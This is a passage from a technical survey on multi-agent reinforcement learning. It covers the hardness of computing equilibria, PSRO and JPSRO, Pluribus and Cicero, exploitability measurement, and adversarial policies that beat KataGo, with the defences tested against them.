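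Accepting an approximate equilibrium makes the computation only partly easier. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, note that for two players with $N$ actions each, finding one remains PPAD-complete if the permitted gain from deviating is $1/N$. For a fixed permitted gain, the best known algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. Special classes of games, such as Markov potential games, can be easier.

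### Players who do not know each other's payoffs

Convergence is also harder to guarantee when players do not know each other's payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell call a learning rule uncoupled if each player's updates depend on everyone's current policies and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. In 2003, they proved that no smooth, deterministic, memoryless uncoupled rule converges stably to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

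Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, explain the argument with three players in a circle. Each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. Let $s_i$ be the probability of player $i$'s first action minus that of the second. Leaving out a constant factor and terms that player $i$ cannot influence, the payoff is

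$$s_i\,(t_i-s_{i+1}),$$

where $t_i$ is a small number that appears only in player $i$'s payoffs. Each player must be indifferent in equilibrium, so the only equilibrium is $s_{i+1}=t_i$ for every $i$. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Start from the game in which all the $t_i$ are zero, so that everyone mixes evenly in equilibrium. Now change only $t_1$. Player 2's equilibrium policy becomes $s_2=t_1$, while the other two still mix evenly.
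2. Player 2's own payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled player 2 must follow the same update rule as before.
3. That rule must leave player 2 at rest at $s_2=t_1$ for every small $t_1$. In other words, when the others mix evenly, player 2 does not react to small changes in its own policy.
4. The same is true of all three players, so the matrix that describes how their movements respond to small displacements has zeros on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to zero. Stable convergence would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible.

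Players can overcome the theorem's limits by using memory and randomness. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that players who remember the last two rounds can reach a deterministic equilibrium whenever one exists, and that random experimentation with finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game. But Babichenko and Rubinstein describe the known uncoupled rules that converge to approximate equilibria as exhaustive search, in which a player who notices that an action is not a best response switches to a random action.

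They also prove that such learning must be slow in some games. For some fixed accuracy, two players with $N$ actions each need a number of rounds that grows at least polynomially with $N$, and $n$ players with two actions each need a number that grows exponentially with $n$. The proof models learning as communication between players who each know only their own payoffs, and measures how much information they must exchange. The result therefore holds even if players have unlimited computing power, memory and randomness, and it does not depend on any conjecture about PPAD. For correlated equilibria, the amount of communication grows only polynomially with the number of players.

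### An impossibility theorem and its limits

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that no continuous, deterministic and memoryless learning rule can converge in every game to exactly the set of Nash equilibria, even if the players know everyone's payoffs and can coordinate their updates. The proof uses a three-action variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided closed loop in the four-dimensional space of policy pairs.

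The obstacle is that this loop surrounds a hole, while the space of all policy pairs has none. If every path led to the loop and the loop as a whole were stable, the motion would continuously shrink the space onto the loop, which is impossible. Some starting points must therefore lead elsewhere. Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria that covers a set of games with positive volume. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it applies to approximate equilibria in which players could gain up to about 0.09 by deviating.

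The main theorem is narrower than the paper's informal summary, which says that in some games no dynamics converge to Nash equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, stresses two limits. First, the loop exists only because the game is degenerate: numerical coincidences give some policies unusually many best responses. Almost all games are non-degenerate. Second, the theorem uses a strong definition of convergence, under which a single measure of progress must fall along every path and have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

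Rules that meet this definition exist for non-degenerate games, and Biggar and colleagues describe two families of them. Rules in the simpler family move straight towards a single Nash equilibrium from everywhere in the space of policies. Rules in the other family divide that space into regions, move towards a different equilibrium in each, and blend the directions near the boundaries so that the motion stays continuous.

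Neither family is practical as a learning method, because computing even one step is intractable. A single step of the first rule gives a line that passes through an equilibrium, and Biggar and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding any equilibrium on a given line. If players could compute the step efficiently, they could find an equilibrium efficiently, and P would equal PPAD. An efficient version of the second rule would imply that fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP. Both consequences are considered very unlikely.

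Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that if some rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game and players can compute each step in polynomial time, then P equals PPAD. This does not follow from the hardness of computing equilibria, because a rule might take exponentially many steps that are each easy to compute. They do prove that if such a rule also has an easily computed measure of progress, then PPAD equals its subclass CLS. They also explain why the usual method of proof, which queries a hypothetical rule at selected points, is unlikely to succeed. For any polynomial number of queries, a convergent rule could return tiny steps that can be computed without it.

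### Markov games: when the policy must not depend on time

In a Markov game, even coarse correlated equilibria can be intractable. The difficulty depends on what the policy may take into account. A stationary policy uses the same joint distribution whenever the players return to a state. A non-stationary Markov policy may also depend on the number of steps so far, and a history-dependent policy on everything that has happened. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, compare the three:

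| Policy depends on | Computing an equilibrium of a known game | Learning one from play |
|---|---|---|
| State only | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |
| State and step number | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Full history | Polynomial | Polynomial |

If the policy may depend on the step number, a program can work backwards from the last step. It solves that step as an ordinary payoff table in every state, uses the resulting values to solve the step before, and continues to the start. If rewards are discounted, it can cut the game off after enough steps with little error. If the policy must be stationary, there is no last step to start from, because the values depend on the same policy they are used to determine.

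The hardness result of Daskalakis and colleagues holds for two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. Their proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state. The players therefore have no simultaneous actions to correlate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium and is just as hard to find. The proof left open whether the problem is easier in games without that structure.

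*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) covers games in which both players influence the rewards but only one influences which state comes next. It shows that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete even with two actions per player, although the equilibria don't reduce to Nash equilibria. Efficient no-regret learning can reach a coarse correlated equilibrium if the players may use one shared random number at the start to choose a stationary policy for each of them. The hardness result doesn't apply to this slightly larger class of policies because the shared number links the players' behaviour across states.

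V-learning, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns history-dependent equilibria without central control. At every state and step, each player estimates its own future reward and runs a no-regret algorithm for bandit feedback, using only its own actions and rewards. The players never estimate values for joint actions, which number almost 10 million per state for ten players with five actions each, compared with 50 individual actions. To play the learned equilibrium, the players use shared random numbers to pick a past episode that visited the current state, and act as they did then. Which episodes they can pick next depends on the last one picked, so the resulting policy is not Markov.

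An earlier algorithm for learning non-stationary Markov policies needed a number of samples that grew exponentially with the number of players. Daskalakis and colleagues reduce this to linear growth with SPoCMAR, a decentralised algorithm that requires shared randomness.

### PSRO with alpha-Rank

PSRO can also alternate between solving a payoff table and training new responses with any number of players, but its usual meta-solver would have to find a Nash equilibrium of a table with several players. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) replaces this meta-solver with alpha-Rank, which builds a graph whose nodes are combinations of policies, one per player. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can raise its payoff by switching policies to reach the second node. Alpha-Rank then follows a random walk along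 the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and weights each node by how often the walk visits it. The weights are unique, so there is no need to choose between several solutions. Nearly all the weight falls on sink components, which are groups of nodes that arrows lead into but not out of.

Ordinary best responses don't work well with these weights. Muller and colleagues give an example with five policies in a symmetric zero-sum game. With particular numbers filled in, the row player's payoffs are:

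| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Strategy X beats every other strategy, so alpha-Rank gives it all the weight in the full game. But when PSRO starts from C, it adds D, then A, then B. Alpha-Rank now gives A and B a third of the weight each, and C and D a sixth each. The best response to this mixture is C, which wins 100 points against B, whereas X wins only 0.1 against any other strategy. C is already in the population, so PSRO stops without finding X.

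Muller and colleagues therefore train a preference-based best response, which maximises the total weight of the policies it beats, regardless of margin. X beats the whole population, so it enters next. In symmetric two-player games, this version always finds at least a cycle within the only sink component. With separate populations for each player, it can get stuck outside every sink component. If the algorithm must keep adding new policies that beat something in the population, it finds at least one complete sink component.

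Such a component describes where players end up if they keep making profitable changes one at a time. This may be a cycle, and it need not be a Nash or correlated equilibrium. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average payoff rather than the number of policies beaten, and the two goals coincide only in special cases, such as games that end in a win or a loss.

In three-player Leduc poker, PSRO reduced NashConv faster with alpha-Rank than with the other meta-solvers tested. In Kuhn poker with three to five players, alpha-Rank was about as fast as projected replicator dynamics. But these experiments used ordinary best responses, so the convergence results for preference-based responses do not explain their outcomes. Alpha-Rank's graph has one node for every combination of policies, and computing the weights can take time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes.

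### PSRO with correlated equilibria

Marris and colleagues keep the joint distribution instead. In their algorithm, joint PSRO or JPSRO, the meta-solver returns a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium over combinations of policies in the population. The next training step depends on which concept the algorithm is aiming for:

- For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one response to the other players' part of the joint distribution.
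- For a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate response for every policy that the device might recommend, against what the others are likely to be playing when it does.

JPSRO converges to the chosen type of equilibrium for the same reason that double oracle terminates. It can also take exponentially long in the worst case. The equilibrium is over whole policies, so each player receives one recommendation before the game begins.

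A payoff table can have infinitely many correlated equilibria, and the meta-solver has to pick one. Marris and colleagues propose the one that minimises $\sum_a\sigma(a)^2$, which spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. It is unique, and quadratic programming finds it in polynomial time. However, spreading the probability can lower the players' payoffs. At the crossroads, the drivers crash 3.3% of the time under this equilibrium and earn 0. A variant that maximises the advantage of obeying the device over disobeying it selects the traffic light.

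In tests with exact best responses, JPSRO quickly reached a coarse correlated equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker. In a trading game where both players receive the same reward, all the exact coarse correlated meta-solvers reached the best possible total, while the traditional PSRO meta-solvers did not.

Liu and colleagues scale the method up by storing all the policies in one neural network, so that new policies can reuse skills such as walking or remembering what they have seen. However, training one policy can change the others in situations they rarely met during training, so later policies would be learning against policies that keep changing. To limit this, their algorithm, NeuPL-JPSRO, keeps a frozen copy of the network during each round and penalises changes to existing policies. It inherits JPSRO's guarantee if the network copies policies perfectly, which real networks do not.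 In small games where the result could be checked, it converged about as fast as exact JPSRO. They also trained it on a capture-the-flag game with visual input, where no exact check is possible.

### Choosing the same equilibrium

Perfect convergence does not ensure that separately trained players work well together. Suppose that training at the crossroads always ends with one driver going and the other waiting, and that each outcome is equally likely. If two drivers come from different training runs, they crash a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time. Each has learned an equilibrium policy without error, yet together they average −2.25. This may also partly explain why agents from different runs did so badly together in laser tag.

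Agreeing on an equilibrium is harder with more players. In the Lemonade Stand Game, an example from Brown and Sandholm, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each compute one separately are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Marris and colleagues point out that even with a correlation device, players still have to agree on which distribution it uses.

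Players whose interests are fully shared can still fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán notes that a central planner can treat a game with a common reward as a single-agent problem over joint actions. But if several joint actions are optimal, players who decide separately may choose parts of different ones.

When players learn together, the learning process determines which equilibrium they reach, and it may not be the best one. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 3, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners tend to settle on hares because that equilibrium is safer against a partner's mistakes, although both would get more by hunting the stag together.

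### Pluribus

Because of these problems, Brown and Sandholm aimed for a six-player poker program that consistently beats strong human players, rather than one that reaches a particular equilibrium. Their program, Pluribus, uses methods from two-player poker that are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with six players.

The poker program Pluribus first learned a blueprint strategy for the whole game through self-play, using Monte Carlo CFR with linear weights in the early iterations. To make the game small enough, its designers allowed between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision and grouped similar hands together. The computation took eight days on a 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

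Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round, unless an opponent makes a bet that differs too much from those in the blueprint. Otherwise it searches a limited number of moves ahead. At the edge of the search, it lets each player choose whether to play the rest of the hand with the blueprint or with one of three variants that fold, call or raise more often. The search therefore gives a lower value to a policy that does well only if opponents stick to the blueprint. This method takes much less computation than evaluating public belief states, which requires more computation as the number of players grows.

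Carnegie Mellon University describes two tests of Pluribus. In the first, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and both lost overall. The second comes closer to testing for equilibrium. If six copies of Pluribus formed an equilibrium, no one who replaced a copy could do better on average than that copy would have done. The two professionals' losses are consistent with an equilibrium, but they do not show that no better reply exists.

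### Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately before each turn, then all move at the same time. Nobody can win without allies, but promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presents Cicero, which combines a language model with planning and reinforcement learning. Cicero infers other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, chooses a plan, and writes messages that support it.

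Cicero's planner addresses equilibrium selection by looking for moves with a high expected reward while penalising departures from a policy that imitates human players. Training through self-play alone could lead to conventions that human players don't share. The imitation policy plays the same role as the magnet policy in regularised policy gradients, but it is learned from records of human games and is meant to keep Cicero compatible with human partners.

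Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. These results measure how well it cooperated and competed with the people in that league, but they do not bound its losses against six opponents working together against it. Even playing a Nash equilibrium would not protect it from such a group, because an equilibrium only ensures that no player can gain by deviating alone.

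## Measuring strength when the game is too large to solve

Many of the theorems for two-player zero-sum games bound exploitability, but nobody can compute it for AlphaZero, DeepStack or DeepNash. Computing it requires finding the best possible reply to the program, which may differ at every position an opponent could reach, and Go has roughly $10^{170}$ positions. If the program searches before each move, determining what it would do in even one position requires a full search. Researchers therefore either look for a strong reply to the program or measure its results against other players.

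### Exact best responses

Computing a best response is easier than computing an equilibrium, because one pass through the game tree is enough. Even so, two-player limit hold'em has $9.17\times10^{17}$ game states, and a pass at three billion states per second would take ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to just over a day on 72 processors. They saved most of the work in three ways:

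- Their program walks through the public events only, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. It then looks up the opponent's policy once where the ordinary method does so up to 1,326 times.
- At the end of a hand, only the ranking of the two hands matters. The program sorts the hands and adds up probabilities in order, without comparing every pair.
- It merges deals that differ only in their suits.

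Johanson and colleagues applied the method to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On this scale, folding every hand loses 750, and professionals aim to win at least 50.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
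| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first, although a worst-case opponent would win more than twice as much from it as from either version of Hyperborean. PULPO, the second most exploitable, won a separate event decided by total winnings against all the other entrants.

The measurements also showed a form of overfitting. The programs' designers had solved a simplified game that groups similar hands together. As CFR ran for longer, exploitability in the simplified game kept falling, as the theory predicts, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

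Limit hold'em is also the game that Cepheus plays. No-limit hold'em and Go are far too large for the method.

### Training an opponent

Reinforcement learning can look for a good reply to a fixed program, as it does in PSRO. The amount that reply wins on average above the value of the game is a lower bound on the program's exploitability, because a best response would win at least as much. Suppose a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1. An adversary that wins 97% of its games, half of them played with each colour, averages 0.94, so the program's exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. A failed attack gives no such information, because the learner may have missed a weakness.

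In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) train an opponent against the policy under test, using an AlphaZero-style search that takes the other side's moves from that policy. In games with hidden information, the search draws the hidden cards or positions from their exact probabilities given the policy. In seven small games where the exact best response was known, the trained opponent won between 95% and 99.9% of what that response would win against policies from 10 iterations of CFR+.

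They then tested two versions of AlphaZero in Go that differed in how their value networks were trained. The first beat the second in 77% of games, but the learned opponent beat the first about 40% of the time and the second about 20%. Head-to-head results would therefore have favoured the version that was easier to exploit.

These percentages also depended on how the opponent trained. When it started against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and moved up in stages to 800, its win rate reached about 90%. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. Either way, the first attacks had greatly underestimated the weakness. Because these win rates are only lower bounds, comparing two of them may not show which true value is higher.

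### Local best response in poker

Poker allows a cheaper test that needs no training. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, which plays ordinary hands against a program while consulting the program's policy. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then assumes that the program will either fold at once or check and call until the end. Under this assumption, a bet of $a$ chips when there is nothing to call is worth

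$$fP+(1-f)\,[\,w(P+a)-(1-w)a\,],$$

where $P$ is the pot, $f$ the probability that the program folds, and $w$ the probability of winning if it doesn't. With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, $f=0.5$ and $w=0.3$, the bet is worth 4.5 chips. If the hand would win 40% of the time after a check, checking is worth only 4, so the test bets.

The table gives the test's winnings in big blinds per hand. A program that folded every hand would lose 0.75. The program in the last row distinguishes all hands but plans for only a few bet sizes.

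| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.43 | 3.30 |
| All hands, few bet sizes | −0.42 | 1.61 | 2.40 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition, where less than 0.024 big blinds per hand separated the top three. Their exploitability is more than a hundred times that margin. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot but lost to it in direct play.

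Much of the weakness came from grouping similar hands. Against Hyperborean 2014, the test strategy won just as much when it was limited to bets the program was built to handle. The last program distinguished every hand, which left room for only a few bet sizes, and it lost heavily to bets outside that set.

The test is greedy, so its result depends on which actions it is allowed. It bets too much too early, so it usually won far more when it had to check or call in the first two rounds. It can also miss a weakness entirely. When limited to the few bet sizes that the last program was designed for, the test lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, while a full best response using the same bets won 0.09.

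Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that won 1.26 big blinds per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot without needing poker heuristics. Local best response won less than this when it could bet in every round, but about three times as much when it waited until later rounds to bet.

### Tournaments and ratings

Tournaments are the usual alternative, and their results depend on who enters. Suppose that program A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each can be exploited completely. Now let one copy of A, eight of B and one of C play each other once, with copies of B splitting their games evenly. Elo ratings, which predict a player's expected score from a difference in rating, come out as follows when fitted to these results:

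| Program | Average score | Elo rating relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | +342 |
| B | 50% | 0 |
| C | 11% | −342 |

A single number per player cannot represent a cycle. The ratings predict that A will score 98% against C, but A loses every game to C. With eight copies of C and one of B, B would come first and A last. With equal numbers of each player, all three would have the same rating, which predicts an even result between any two of them even though the winner is certain.

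Ratings work well if strength is mostly transitive, meaning that a player who beats B usually also beats the players B beats. They also make results comparable between studies. For the same reason, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its 9×9 Go program against GnuGo and Pachi, two older programs that earlier studies used. Games against such opponents can show that a program has reached a certain level, but they are of little use in predicting how it would do against a player looking for its weaknesses.

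### Matches against people

A match against a top player tests a program against someone who can adapt during the match, but it is short and its result depends on the conditions. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the open-source program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the value of this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. He lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, using an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points.

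Three games at one handicap give a rough idea of the gap between KataGo and the best human under those conditions, but they do not measure exploitability. A longer match comes closer if the human can look for a repeatable weakness, as Niemeijer could against Ataraxos. Even then, a human can try only a tiny fraction of possible strategies.

### Adversaries that beat KataGo

KataGo learns by AlphaZero-style self-play, and even without search it is competitive with top professionals. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries against frozen copies of it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Their method changes AlphaZero's training in three ways:

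1. The adversary plays against KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it does not learn to imitate KataGo.
2. When its search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it takes the move from KataGo's network.
3. It starts from random play against an early version of KataGo. As it improves, it faces later versions, and then versions that search more.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. When the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

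They repeated the attack on the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically gives itself a winning chance above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary ran 600 simulations per move and also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
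|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but the simulations rely on the same network that evaluates the ring incorrectly.

The adversary is weak at Go. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes how a novice on the research team beat it convincingly. The test was somewhat unfair to the adversary, whose search assumed that its opponent would play like KataGo. The three players still form a cycle, in which the novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

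A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Shin, playing ordinary strong Go, had needed a two-stone handicap in his own favour. Other players have since used the ring strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, which share the weakness.

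### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions that contained such rings. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but after further training against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of this defence and tested two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

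| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The adversary in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other adversaries still used rings. To a human, the variants differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's defence against one did not reliably work against the next.

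Training a program to defend against a known attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so the bottleneck was finding enough different attacks. Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since training against an opponent that evaluates positions in the same way does little to make a program explore positions that both misjudge. They suggest that PSRO or DeepNash's method might find strategies that exploit these errors and train the program to resist them, but they did not test either.

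More recent work has looked for ways to find weaknesses that need less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which, without training an opponent, searches for situations where a policy does badly. Such a situation adds to exploitability only if an opponent can bring it about. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Ke Jie, winner of eight world titles, said on a livestream that people can beat top Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones. This is a player's account, not a controlled test of a particular version.

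### Choosing a standard

A program can be highly exploitable and still not lose to any opponent it actually meets. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win the full 135 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Hyperborean without already knowing its complete strategy. Most opponents also play too few games to find a weakness by trial and error. For a tournament with a known field, average winnings against that field are the right measure, and a program that gives up some safety to exploit weak entrants may be the better choice, as PULPO was. Timbers and colleagues likewise suggest giving more weight to direct play when adversaries have little access to a program.

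Worst-case strength matters when a program stays fixed and opponents can study it or have a strong incentive to. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection because people learned the ring strategy from records of games against one program and used it against others. Exploitability is also the right measure for testing whether a learning algorithm has the properties proved for it, because it doesn't depend on a choice of opponents. Researchers can run this test in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, such as the five in a recent benchmark.

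An intermediate standard is how hard it is to find a successful attack. Tseng and colleagues ask how much computation an adversary needs, whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, and whether extra search during play removes the weakness. The same program can do better on one of these tests than on another. After KataGo had gone through nine rounds of defence, the separately trained adversary needed only 500 GPU-days to win over 60% of games against it at 256 simulations per move, less than the original adversary had needed against the undefended program. But at 4,096 simulations per move, the adversary won only 4% of games after about 1,400 GPU-days, when its progress had levelled off.

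## How the frameworks compare with ordinary reinforcement learning

For about a decade, most researchers who worked on games with hidden information believed, with good reason, that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play would fail there. Policy gradients can cycle, and some value-based methods cannot mix actions. Researchers therefore built deep learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and their papers included proximal policy optimisation (PPO) mostly as a baseline that the new methods beat.

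In 2025, Rudolph and colleagues challenged this belief with the policy gradient hypothesis, which holds that properly tuned generic policy gradient methods do at least as well as deep reinforcement learning based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. They proposed it because PPO's update resembles that of magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which does well in such games. The hypothesis covers only self-play methods that, like MMD, keep the policy random and limit the size of each update.

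If PPO is good enough, something else must explain its poor record. Rudolph and his co-authors suggest that researchers who expected PPO to fail may not have tuned it well. Many papers also judged it by matches between programs, which make it hard to tell which settings are better because the results can form cycles. The entropy bonuses used in single-agent tasks may also be too small for these games.

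### Five games and 7,000 runs

Most earlier papers reported exact exploitability only for tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. A learner in Leduc keeps returning to the same few decisions and needs precise probabilities for them, whereas in a large game it must act sensibly in a vast number of situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five larger games.

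Four of the five games are played on a 3×3 board. They are phantom tic-tac-toe, dark hex, and an "abrupt" version of each. Players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell learns that it is taken and chooses another, or loses the turn in the abrupt versions. Each of these games has between 6 and 27 million information sets. The fifth game, Liar's Dice, has about 52 million. Each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make rising claims about all four dice until one player challenges.

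The study compared seven methods. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented CFR. The generic policy gradient methods were PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO with a separate phase for training its value estimates. R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash, was the seventh. All used networks of the same size, with three layers of 512 units, and training had two stages:

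1. For each method and game, the researchers drew 50 combinations of settings at random, mostly by multiplying each default value by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They ran each combination with three random seeds for 10 million steps, which made 5,250 runs.
2. They took the five combinations with the lowest average exploitability and ran each again with 10 fresh seeds, which made another 1,750 runs. The fresh seeds keep a combination that was merely lucky in the first stage from looking good in the final results.

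### What the benchmark found

None of the four specialised methods outperformed the generic policy gradient methods, which all performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched or nearly matched them in a few cases. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO also did badly, except that some runs found an exact equilibrium in ordinary dark hex. PSRO did not need to mix policies in that game because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

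Rudolph and colleagues plot most of their results but give exact numbers for PSRO and for algorithms that store the whole game in tables. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) later reported numerical results for PPO, PPG and MMD in some of the same games. The table combines both sources. The networks and amounts of training differ, so only large gaps between the neural methods are meaningful.

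| Method | Abrupt dark hex | Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted CFR, tabular | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| CFR, tabular | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Fictitious play, tabular | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| PPG | 0.124 | 0.126 |
| PPO | 0.138 | 0.120 |
| MMD | 0.139 | 0.120 |
| PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| PSRO, median setting | 1.000 | 0.989 |

Exploitability is at most 1. Abrupt dark hex has no draws, so a worst-case opponent would win about 57% of games against PPO and all of them against the median PSRO policy.

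The policy gradients are more than a hundred times as exploitable as Discounted CFR. The hypothesis therefore concerns neural methods that learn from sampled play, not the use of CFR where a program can store the whole game and go through it 512 times, as the tabular algorithms did here.

PSRO's results got worse when the runs were repeated with longer training, to check whether each new policy had been trained too briefly. The original settings allowed between 125 and 8,000 episodes per policy, and the repeated runs used 2,500 to 160,000. Because the total was fixed at 10 million steps, longer training left time for fewer policies, so we can't tell from this test how PSRO would do with a much larger budget.

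Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking. The generic policy gradients beat or matched the other methods. They generally beat PSRO by a wider margin than a near-equilibrium policy computed with discounted CFR did. Rudolph and his co-authors suggest that the entropy bonus may push policies towards equilibria that respond better to an opponent's mistakes.

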